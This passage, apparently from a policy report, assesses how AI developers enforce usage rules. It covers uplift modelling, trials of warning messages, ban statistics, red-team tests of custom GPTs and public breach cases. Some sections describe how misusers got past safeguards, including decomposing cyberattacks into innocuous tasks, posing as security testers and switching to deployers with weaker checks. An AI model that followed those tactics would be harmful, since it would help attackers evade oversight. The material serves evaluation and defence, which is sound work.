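The uplift model converts these hours into expected harm. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends *t* hours, and *f*(*t*) describes how many hours misusers are willing to spend. Experts estimate *a*, *D* and *f*. The integral is the average chance of success across all misusers.

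The developer calculates this risk twice, once for a world with the safeguarded assistant and once for a world without the assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below the limit.

In the model, safeguards only make the work take longer. If *p*₁(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* with an unguarded assistant, *p*₂(*t*) is the chance with safeguards, and *E* is the extra time needed to get past them, then *p*₂(*t* + *E*) = *p*₁(*t*). For example, if a misuser has a 10% chance of success after 200 hours with the unguarded assistant and the safeguards add 130 hours, the misuser needs 330 hours for the same 10% chance.

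An unenforced use policy doesn't delay misusers, so it gets no credit as a safeguard in this model. If the policy or the fear of arrest discourages people from starting, that effect belongs in *a*, just as layer of protection analysis would put it in the initiating event frequency. The model includes reports to the police among the safeguards but counts only the time misusers lose because of them.

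### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a harmful project takes 200 hours with an unguarded assistant and 500 hours without any assistant. Everyone who puts in the required time succeeds. Among misusers willing to spend 200 hours, half would spend 300, a quarter would spend 400, and the share keeps halving with every further 100 hours.

Suppose a misuser is willing to spend up to 300 hours on a project that would take 240 hours without bans, including 40 hours to get past the refusals and classifiers. With bans, the misuser has to replace the account six times. If each replacement takes 15 hours, the project takes 330 hours and the misuser gives up. If each takes half an hour, the project takes 243 hours and the misuser finishes.

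The table applies the same calculation to all the misusers. Without the assistant, 12.5% of them would put in the 500 hours and succeed, so the uplift is the share who persist minus 12.5%.

| Time to replace an account | Total time | Share who persist | Uplift | Uplift removed by bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 240 hours | 76% | 63% | None |
| 30 minutes | 243 hours | 74% | 62% | 2% |
| 5 hours | 270 hours | 62% | 49% | 22% |
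| 15 hours | 330 hours | 41% | 28% | 56% |

The developer bans the same person six times in each of the last three rows, but the benefit ranges from 2% to 56%. The number of bans alone is therefore not enough to estimate how much risk they remove. The benefit also depends on how often the developer detects the misuser. If the developer caught them three times instead of six, bans that each delayed them by 15 hours would remove 32% of the uplift.

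Bans could remove all of the uplift if each one set misusers back by more than about 43 hours, since they would then do better without the assistant. But this result depends on the invented figures for how long people persist. If the number of misusers still trying halved only every 1,000 hours, bans that set them back by 15 hours each would remove about a third of the uplift. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose assumptions that err on the side of caution.

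### Where the model stops working for sub-deployers

The example safety case is about an assistant that the developer hosts and controls. Several of its assumptions fail when users access the assistant through other firms.

| What the safety case assumes | What it leaves out in a chain of firms |
|---|---|
| The misuser is a novice with little money | A skilled employee of a business client who already has access |
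| A banned user has to pass the developer's identity checks again | Other products built on the same model, with weaker checks |
| The developer hosts the model | Copies of open weights, which run without accounts |
| Nobody outside the developer is likely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards | A deployer that switches off a filter or skips identity checks |
| The developer can correct a problem within a month | The time each firm takes to pass on a warning and act |

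In the invented chain, replacing a banned Alder account might take 15 hours. But if signing up for Cedar's app takes half an hour, a person banned by Alder can go there instead, and the benefit of the ban falls from 56% to about 2%. Alder's estimate should therefore use the easiest sign-up among the products that give access to its model. Alder would also need either a ban evaluation for each deployer that runs its own identity checks, or a contract that imposes the same checks on every deployer and evidence that those checks work.

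The month allowed for corrections may also be too short. If Alder takes a month to find a problem and its contracts then give Birch and Cedar a month each to respond, the delay takes up all three months in the simulation.

The model also covers only one assistant at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that malicious operators may use different AI models for different stages of their work. A ban that sends someone to a rival's model can lower the first developer's estimated uplift without preventing the harm. That reduction may be enough to show that this assistant adds little risk, but it does not show that the ban made anyone safer.

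### Whether people read the terms

Most consumers do not read the terms they accept. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken about 16 minutes to read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed clauses that allowed the network to share their data with the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

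A reward for reading terms does not seem to help much if the offer is in the text people skip. *The No-Reading Problem* (2014) describes a software company, PC Pitstop, that offered money in its licence to users who read that section and got in touch. Four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

These studies make it hard to argue that a ban changes behaviour because users have read it. Users may still know of a ban without reading it, since most people can guess that an AI company forbids help with nerve agents. An unread policy is a bigger problem for rules that people would not guess, such as a requirement that a qualified person review automated decisions on insurance claims.

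### Warnings at the moment of decision

People are more likely to notice a warning that interrupts them. A group of mainly Australian researchers tested this kind of warning by building a real men's fitness website with fake adverts for pornography sites. They chose subjects close to illegal material but kept the images legal. When visitors clicked on an advert, a computer randomly sent them either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first. None of them knew they were in a study. The researchers measured how many then clicked "enter".

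| Trial | People | Entered without a warning | Entered after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site, 2017 to 2019 | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| Site asking men to upload sexual images of women, 2019 to 2020 | 528 | 60% | 38% to 43% |
| "Barely legal" site, published in 2024 | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47% |

The 2017 to 2019 figures come from *Effects of automated messages on internet users*. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) found that a text warning about the law roughly doubled the odds of people staying out of the image-sharing site (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.2 times). An animation of a man being arrested made no significant difference beyond the text. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) found that two messages pointing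 people towards help multiplied the odds of staying out by about three and four, compared with five for a deterrent message.

Some of the effect may come from the interruption itself, because people who saw a warning had one more chance to leave than the others did. The image-sharing trial had no group that saw a neutral message, which would have helped test this. The trials also don't show whether people who left went to another site.

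The warnings also mainly deterred the less committed visitors. In the image-sharing trial, 98 of the 177 people who saw the text warning continued to the entrance page, and 76 of those 98 (78%) clicked "enter", compared with 64% of people who reached the page without a warning. A developer worried about a few determined misusers should expect a benefit smaller than the headline figures.

Warnings to people who have already broken into a computer have had much less effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department catalogue of crime-prevention programmes, rates the pornography warnings "Effective" on the basis of two of these trials, but rates warning banners for intruders "Ineffective". Researchers at American universities set up vulnerable computers and showed some intruders a banner about surveillance or prosecution. In a trial with 660 computers, the banner did not stop intruders from typing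 commands or coming back. In another, with 86 computers, it shortened visits but did not make them less frequent. A third trial, with 502 computers, found no effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed access to its files.

Some of the intruders may have been automated programs, which a threat of prosecution cannot deter. The human intruders had already decided to break the law, whereas someone who clicks on an advert may be curious and unsure whether the site is legal. A person planning a chemical attack is more like the intruders. Warnings are more likely to work on an AI user who doesn't know that a request isn't allowed, such as an amateur security tester about to scan someone else's network.

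### Certainty, severity and a police campaign that did not clearly repeat its success

Deterrence depends on how likely and how severe people expect punishment to be, and many criminologists think likelihood matters more. Research on DDoS attacks, which flood a website or game server with traffic, gives this some support. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ad Targeting Gamers Successfully Cuts Cybercrime* reports a Cambridge and Strathclyde study of police action in Britain and the United States. Prison sentences had no widespread effect, and high-profile arrests reduced attacks for only two weeks. Shutting down the attackers' infrastructure and showing targeted adverts had sharper and longer effects.

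This was an imperfect test of the certainty of punishment against its severity, because shutting down a service removes the means of attack as well as making punishment seem closer, and a sentence in one country may not worry attackers in another. The 2017 to 2019 warning trial compared the two more directly by randomly assigning people to different messages. A warning that police can trace users worked about as well as a warning that viewing the material may be illegal and lead to arrest, and around half of each group entered the site. But the groups had only 81 and 99 people, and neither warning included the chance of arrest or the length of a sentence.

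In the British study, the National Crime Agency showed the adverts to people searching for terms related to DDoS attacks. The researchers thought the campaign might have kept demand for attacks from growing for seven or eight months. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, also describes a rising trend that flattened.

Police elsewhere then tried the same approach. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries. It used records of about two million attacks to compare changes in attack numbers there with changes in six similar countries without campaigns. The results were mixed, and the campaigns did not clearly reduce attacks in the short term.

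The campaigns may have had an effect too small to detect. In data from one attack service, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands. If adverts persuaded a fifth of Dutch attackers to stop, attacks on the Netherlands would fall by only about a tenth. In Norway, Google also ended the police campaign early for allegedly breaking one of its advertising policies. Even so, Moneva and Leukfeldt had expected to detect any effect. One apparently successful campaign is also weak evidence of what a similar warning would do elsewhere.

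### Which results apply to companies under contract

None of these experiments tested companies. The reading studies followed consumers, and the warning trials observed anonymous people deciding in seconds. A large deployer has lawyers who read its contracts, and several people may have to approve a new product. A three-person start-up that accepts standard terms online may behave more like a consumer.

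Prichard and colleagues cite studies in which letters to people whom an organisation could identify showed some promise for reducing insurance fraud and tax evasion. These studies may be closer to a deployer's situation, because a deployer knows that the developer can identify it and find it again. A credible threat of inspection is therefore more likely to deter a deployer than an anonymous user, though the studies did not test commercial contracts.

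Bans probably delay companies more than individuals. Cedar might need weeks to adapt and retest its app for another developer's model, and its customers could leave in the meantime. That risk gives an honest but careless firm a strong reason to obey a rule it expects Alder to enforce. The threat of a ban gives much less protection against a firm set up for misuse, which has no customers to lose.

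For a firm with few assets, the chance of being caught may matter more than the size of the penalty. If a start-up has $20,000 and a 1% chance each year of being caught breaking a condition, its expected loss is $200 a year under any penalty above $20,000, because it can't lose more than it has. Raising the chance of being caught to 10% raises the expected loss to $2,000 a year.

Recent studies of AI users have mostly examined how much the models help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Aguirre, van Soest and Sperisen examine this question for cyberattacks in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study with human participants. Such studies can estimate the chances of success with and without an assistant,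 which Clymer and colleagues need, but they do not measure whether rules discourage people from trying.

A developer could test whether warnings deter misuse. When the model refuses a suspicious request, the developer could randomly decide whether to add a warning that staff review such requests and may close the account, then compare how many people in each group try again over the next month. The test would have to follow people across accounts and products, because otherwise a user who moved to a new account would count as deterred.

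## Measured enforcement and compliance in deployed systems

In the example safety case, the benefit of bans depends on how often the developer catches misusers. Developers publish some figures on the accounts they ban, and outside researchers have tested products built on their models. The share of breaches that a developer detects is harder to work out from either kind of evidence.

### What developers count

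Anthropic has published ban figures for four half-year periods. The table's ban figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and three editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, January 2026 and July 2026). The number of appeals for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign against account bans, which reproduces Anthropic's figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
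|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. Misuse may have increased, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it or stricter about what it tolerates. Automated sign-ups could also explain part of the rise, because one fraudster who opens 1,000 accounts can add 1,000 bans.

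The totals combine very different breaches. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company may ban an account for repeatedly violating the usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, or breaking the terms of service. Anthropic does not break down the 11.4 million by reason. If most of those users had signed up from unsupported locations, the figure would be weak evidence about misuse involving weapons or cyberattacks.

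One-off breaches may not appear in the totals. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar approach, in which the company warned or suspended users who repeatedly sent prohibited requests and banned them in severe cases. Someone who asks one dangerous question, gets a useful answer and never returns would probably keep their account.

The detection rate is *D* / (*D* + *M*), where *D* is the number of breaches the developer detects and *M* is the number it misses. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for seeking help with weapons. If 1,250 accounts sought such help, the developer caught 80% of them, but if 10,000 did, it caught 10%. The detection rate therefore can't be calculated from the ban count alone. Knowing the total number of accounts would not be enough either, because most users never sought such help.

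Reports to the authorities have the same limitation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with a database of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect new images. Hash matching works well because people share the same images repeatedly. It would not help with a question about nerve agents, which a user can phrase in many ways.

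Anthropic says it uses these two methods on its own services, so the figures may leave out material that people upload through a cloud partner. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on disrupted operations also leave out undetected operations.

### How much developers disclose about enforcement

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by university researchers, scored ten developers on what they made public, using 100 yes-or-no indicators (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). The average score for usage policies was 44%. At that time the indicators covered whether a developer explained how it enforced its policy, and whether it gave users reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal.

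*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, dropped the indicators on reasons and appeals. It added one on whether the developer publishes enforcement statistics and another on whether it discloses how its rules differ between regions. The 13 developers averaged 69% on acceptable-use policies, but this is not directly comparable with the 2023 score because the indicators changed.

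The 69% also overstates how transparent developers are about enforcement. Two of the five indicators cover who may use the model and for what, and all 13 developers met both. The developers earned only 19 of 39 possible points (49%) on the other three, which cover the enforcement process, enforcement statistics and regional differences.

| Developer | Acceptable-use score | Points for process, statistics and regions |
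|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Google | 80% | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | 60% | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | 40% | 0 of 3 |

Anthropic met the indicator on enforcement statistics, but Meta did not. Microsoft declined to take part. The scores cover disclosures in 2025, and some developers may have published more since.

A developer can earn full marks by publishing statistics, even if it catches very few misusers. The Index also found that no developer published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Without usage statistics, outsiders cannot calculate bans per million conversations, which would make two six-month periods easier to compare.

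### Custom chatbots tested against OpenAI's own rules

Outside tests can find breaches that a developer missed. OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, chatbots that other people make by giving an OpenAI model instructions, documents or connections to other services. OpenAI uses both software and staff to review each one before publication. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how many broke the rules despite this review.

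1. They searched the store for words connected with three of OpenAI's rules, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". This produced 821 chatbots, of which they could test 782.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five direct requests for each chatbot, based on its description. One example asked how to create a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent.
3. The researchers sent the requests through the ordinary website.
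4. GPT-4o judged each answer against a detailed version of the rule. A single prohibited answer was enough for the chatbot to fail.

Overall, 58.7% of the chatbots failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romance, about two thirds for academic cheating and 7.4% for cybersecurity. Because the researchers chose the chatbots by keyword, these are not failure rates for the whole store.

The romance figure also depends on how the researchers interpreted the rule. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", whereas the researchers failed any chatbot that engaged in romantic role-play. A relationship-advice chatbot that agreed to one such request would fail, even though its purpose was allowed.

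The automated judge agreed with a person on 39 of 40 answers. But a chatbot fails if even one of its five answers is bad, so a judge that wrongly objected to 1.5% of acceptable answers would fail about 7% of chatbots that had done nothing wrong. The 7.4% for cybersecurity could therefore be mostly error. However, the test used only simple requests, and Rodriguez and colleagues think true non-compliance is probably higher because real users can be more persistent or devious.

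The researchers could repeat 688 of the tests on GPT-4 without any customisation. In 382 of these, the custom chatbot had failed, and GPT-4 failed on the same request in 348 (91%). The makers of these chatbots had mostly passed on what OpenAI's model already did. A contract making them responsible for every prohibited answer would have imposed a duty they had little power to fulfil, while OpenAI could have fixed many of the failures by changing the model. Some makers, though, had clearly broken the romance rule on purpose, and a few of their chatbots advertised similar services elsewhere.

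Rodriguez and colleagues sent their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later the company thanked them and asked them to report each chatbot through a public form, which the researchers considered impractical for so many chatbots. After two weeks, seven of the reported chatbots had disappeared from the store. An earlier paper, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), had already found banned "girlfriend" chatbots with a simple search, and the same search still worked in the later study.

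The whole test cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) collected 119,274 custom GPTs, and testing all of them at that price would cost about $1,500. OpenAI has since replaced the models in the study, so the failure rates may be out of date. Still, the low cost suggests that a developer could afford to run such tests regularly.

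### A required document and what it contains

Compliance can look much better when researchers check only whether a required document exists. OpenAI requires custom GPTs that use outside services to link to a privacy policy. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found working links for 92 of 109 services (84%). But OpenAI did not review the contents of the policies, and one maker had left in the example address from a template.

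*An In-Depth Investigation* compared privacy policies with the data that these connections to outside services actually collected. Only 5.8% of the connections clearly disclosed their data collection, and several collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. The two studies used different samples, so comparing them does not give the exact gap between paperwork and practice. But a developer that checked only whether its deployers' contracts contained the required ban could easily get a result like the 84%.

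Usage rules are also harder to pass on when the platform in the middle has none of its own. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) found that Coze and Cici had no usage guidelines for app developers.

### Restrictions that disappear between model and application

Custom GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can remove them. Open-weight models spread through model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, and their use restrictions depend on people attaching the right licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found Responsible AI Licences on 12.1% of Hugging Face's models, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. People who wrote their own versions of Responsible AI Licences had added, removed or reworded restrictions. A company monitoring compliance across many models would therefore need to know which version applied to each.

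In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happens to these licences when programmers use the models. They selected 9,112 popular models on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. They kept only the files whose code ran a model instead of just naming it in a comment, which left 136,375 repositories and about 7,000 models.

Software then identified the licences in each repository and compared them with the model's licence. Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 35.5% had conflicting licences. In 85% of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, which often restricts use, and the repository had a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the linked repository kept a licence of that kind in only 0.4% of cases.

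The result depends heavily on which licence combinations count as conflicts. The conflict rate fell to 3.2% with a compatibility table from the European Union and to 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that their own table is better because the others were made for ordinary software and do not cover restrictions on use. That is a good reason to reject the low figures, but it does not establish that 35.5% of the links broke a licence.

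A programmer can put a permissive licence on their own code without changing the model's licence. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that AI licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even if its own code has a different licence. Many of the repositories may contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. Anyone who runs that code gets the weights from a site that displays the original licence, but the restriction is easy to miss because the repository's licence does not mention it.

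This objection has less force when someone publishes a modified model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of adapted models on Hugging Face with those of the models they were adapted from. When the licence changed, it tended to change from a restrictive or commercial licence to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified Gemma model to include the licence, so replacing it with a permissive one is more clearly a breach.

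Jewitt and colleagues' study is also limited to popular models and public Python code, and it relies on licence labels that people chose themselves. A commercial deployer with a legal department may take more care. The study measures whether restrictions reach the next person, which doesn't show whether anyone breaks them, since someone who never saw a ban on surveillance may have no interest in surveillance.

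The earlier chain of Birch, Cedar and Dogwood assumed that each firm passed on a condition 90% of the time. The 84% for working privacy links is fairly close to this, but the 5.8% for clear disclosure and the 0.4% for AI licences are far below it. A developer therefore cannot simply assume 90% in a safety case, especially if nobody checks.

Hosting sites can sometimes enforce a licence after a developer has lost control of its model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing, citing a restriction in the licence of an earlier project that the model depended on. Such a takedown only prevents new downloads from that site.

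### What the developer can see on each route

The developer's chance of noticing a breach depends on how the user reaches the model.

| Route | What the developer may see | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app or API | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Who is really behind an account |
| A custom chatbot on its platform | Conversations and the maker's instructions | What a connected outside service does with the data |
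| A deployer's product | Requests and answers under the deployer's account | Which of the deployer's users sent them |
| A cloud platform | Whatever the contract allows, perhaps only the amount of use | The content of conversations |
| Open weights | Downloads and public code | Private use |

Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lacked information from deployers about how much people used their models and for what.

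The overall detection rate is the average of the rates for each route, weighted by the share of misuse that goes through it. Suppose 40% of misuse goes through a developer's own accounts, and the developer catches 80% of it. Another 40% goes through deployers, and the developer catches 50% of that. The remaining 20% uses copies of the model weights, and the developer catches none of it. The overall rate is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 52%.

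If misusers learn which routes have the weakest monitoring, this average will fall even if the monitoring stays the same. Suppose 60% of misuse shifts to the copied weights, with 20% on the developer's own accounts and 20% through its deployers. The overall rate is then 26%. A safety case that reported only the 80% rate for the developer's own accounts would make the controls look about three times as effective as they are.

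### Estimating the detection rate

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant requests that break the rules, as in the test proposed for Alder's chain. An outside team would send them from accounts that monitoring staff cannot tell from real ones. If staff act on 48 of 60, the measured rate is 80%, but with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 88%.

To be 95% confident of catching at least nine in ten misuse requests, a developer needs to catch 29 planted requests out of 29, or at least 45 out of 46. Each test covers one kind of misuse on one route, so a developer with four routes and five kinds of misuse might need 20 tests, although it could concentrate on the combinations that matter most to its safety case.

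Testers also have to agree on what counts as a breach. In the custom GPT study, three people independently judged a sample of requests and answers. Their agreement was high for direct requests (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) but only 0.13 for requests disguised as fiction or role-play. The researchers therefore left disguised requests out of the main test. A safety case has to cover disguised requests, so the developer would first have to write rules clear enough for experts to classify them consistently.

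Test purchases check the firms further down the chain. A tester might pose as a new customer with a vague company name and an interest in toxic chemicals, approach 50 randomly chosen deployers, and record how many ask questions, how many show the required restrictions and how many grant access at once. This could find a deployer that signed the right contract but never trained its sales staff. Testers should also choose some deployers because they look risky, since a misuser would not pick one at random.

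A developer can estimate how common breaches are, including those that monitoring missed, by having trained staff audit a random sample of conversations. This works for fairly common breaches, such as companies letting a model decide insurance claims without human review, but it works badly for rare ones. If one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Finding none would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300,000 such conversations in a billion.

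Random audits are more practical for checking deployers. A developer that requires 400 deployers to run a filter could inspect 50 of them at random and reasonably estimate how many comply, provided the contract allows inspection and the deployers do not know in advance who will be inspected.

A developer with two ways of finding breaches can use the overlap between them to estimate how many both missed. Suppose software identifies 200 accounts that sell access to banned services, and users report 50. If 20 accounts appear on both lists, the software found 40% of the accounts that users reported, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all such accounts. There would then be about 500 in total, and both methods would have missed about 270.

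This estimate is reliable only if the two methods work independently. If both tend to find careless offenders, the overlap will be too large and the developer will overestimate its detection rate. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that it uses both automatic detection and user reports for services covered by that law, so it may already have some of the data for this calculation. The calculation is unlikely to work for a lone user who privately asks about pathogens, because nobody else sees the conversation to report it.

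A good estimate would probably combine these methods, and the developer would need to repeat it after major changes to its model or monitoring. The developer should also report how long detection took.

### The costs of strict enforcement

A developer could raise its detection rate by acting on weaker evidence, but it would also punish more innocent users. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, equal to 10.6% of the number of appeals. In the previous six months it reversed 1,700, or 3.3%. The rise in bans may therefore have brought a higher rate of mistakes, although Anthropic could instead have become more lenient on appeal.

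The number of wrongful bans is as uncertain as the number of missed breaches. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of all bans, but if the 10.6% reversal rate for appeals also applied to people who did not appeal, the total would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is probably too high, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. However, some wrongly banned people may not know how to appeal or may open an account with a competitor instead.

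A wrongful ban does more harm when the account belongs to a business. If Birch disconnected Cedar over one Dogwood employee's misuse, all of Cedar's clients would lose access. Birch therefore has a good reason to wait for stronger evidence, but waiting gives the employee more time to continue. Monitoring by Cedar would reduce this conflict between avoiding wrongful bans and stopping misuse quickly.

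Developers can also respond to suspicious requests less visibly, by refusing them or switching the user to a weaker model. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without such notice, a biologist may trust a worse answer without knowing to ask for an exemption. But the notice also shows misusers which requests attract attention, so they can try different wording.

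Strict enforcement can remove some of the evidence that a safety case needs. Rodriguez and colleagues sent nearly 4,000 requests designed to produce prohibited answers. Monitoring software might have had trouble distinguishing these from a determined rule-breaker's requests, and a developer that banned every repeat offender might have stopped the study before it found most of the 459 failing chatbots. An exemption for researchers would solve this only if the developer could verify their identities, because misusers could otherwise claim to be researchers.

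Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, even when it works well. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are trying to make a weapon. Its software flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That is 90 misusers and about 100,000 innocent people, so staff would have to read the conversations of about 1,100 innocent people to find each misuser. If the developer instead banned every flagged user without reading their conversations, more than 99.9% of the bans would be wrong.

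More specific signals, such as several related requests over a month, would reduce false alarms, but the developer would have to store conversations for longer to detect those signals. A hospital or law firm with confidential records might then prefer to run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor any of its use.

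## Discovered breaches and how developers responded

The table compares eight publicly known breaches from 2024 to 2026. These cases show who noticed the breach, what the developer did, and sometimes whether the offender got access back. They can't be used to estimate how often developers miss misuse, because a breach becomes publicly known only if somebody notices it.

| Case | Who broke which rule | Who found it | How long it had run | What the developer did | Access afterwards |
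|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean.Bot, a political chatbot (2024) | A deployer: no campaigning or impersonation | Unclear, but the bot was public | A few days | OpenAI removed the deployer's account | Unclear |
| ChatBIT, a military chatbot (2024) | Researchers with a copy of Llama: no military use | Reporters | At least four months | Meta called the use unauthorised | Never lost |
| Celebrity deepfakes made through Azure (2024) | Outsiders with leaked keys: no explicit images of real people | Microsoft | Unclear | Microsoft sued and seized a website | Unclear |
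| Espionage with Claude (2025) | Users: no cyberattacks | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days | Unclear |
| Kumma, a talking toy (2025) | A deployer: protection of under-18s | A consumer group | Unclear | OpenAI suspended the toymaker | Apparently back within weeks |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic (2026) | A user: no covert influence operations | An investigative project | Unclear | Anthropic removed the account | Unclear |
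| Data theft with stolen Claude keys (2026) | Thieves: no cyberattacks | Anthropic | About three weeks on one key | Anthropic banned accounts | Unclear |
| A platform for virologists (2026) | A reseller: no service in its region | Anthropic's classifier | Unclear | Anthropic banned accounts and helped take down relays | Back within days |

It is unclear how long the breach had run in five of the eight cases. Anthropic, for example, gave the month when it detected the espionage campaign but not when the campaign began. Anyone writing a safety case needs both dates to work out how long a misuser can expect to go unnoticed.

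### Products that broke the rules in public

In January 2024 a group campaigning for Dean Phillips, a congressman seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, hired the AI start-up Delphi to build a chatbot that would imitate him in conversations with voters. Delphi built the chatbot, Dean.Bot, on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's policies banned political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. GZERO Media reports that OpenAI shut the bot down after a few days and suspended Delphi.

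The two companies disagreed about why the breach happened. OpenAI said the developer was "knowingly violating" its policies, according to Rappler. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that the terms allowed the bot, according to NY1 (2024). The bot told users that it was an AI tool. A check before launch would probably have prevented the breach if Delphi misread the rules, but OpenAI had stopped requiring approval for apps in 2022. If Delphi knew it was breaking the rules, the risk of losing its account did not deter it.

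The Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to talk to children. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the bear and found that it would discuss sexual fetishes and explain how to find knives. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* dates the group's report to 13 November 2025. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* reports that OpenAI then confirmed to the group that it had suspended FoloToy. Fox News adds that the toymaker had violated policies that protect under-18s.

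FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and began a safety audit, but it resumed sales before the end of November. Futurism found that customers could again choose an OpenAI model for the bear, this time GPT-5.1. FoloToy said it had added safeguards and better filters. These may have justified restoring access, but a safety case would need someone other than the toymaker to repeat the consumer group's tests on the new models.

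The end user of this product was a child, who could hardly agree to a usage policy. Passing the restrictions on to users would have achieved nothing, so FoloToy had to meet the condition itself. OpenAI was better placed than most developers in a supply chain to notice the breach, because GPT-4o runs on servers and not inside the toy, but the suspension came only after outsiders had bought a bear and talked to it.

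Outsiders also drew attention to misuse in early 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, many of which appeared on the social network X. xAI's policy already banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. The company responded mainly by restricting what the image tool would produce. Unlike banning users one at a time, this restriction also affects people who have never read the policy. Safety engineers see the same advantage in changing equipment instead of instructions.

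### Misuse hidden in ordinary requests

The espionage campaign was harder to detect. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. False claims like this make it risky to exempt researchers without verifying who they are. The operators also divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own.

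Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. The attacks were much faster than this response, though ten days may be quick for an investigation. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, break in and explore the internal systems, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Even at four hours each, an account that stayed open for all ten days would have had time for 60 such sequences in a row.

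Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian group that also benefited from dividing up its work on malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over smaller sessions.

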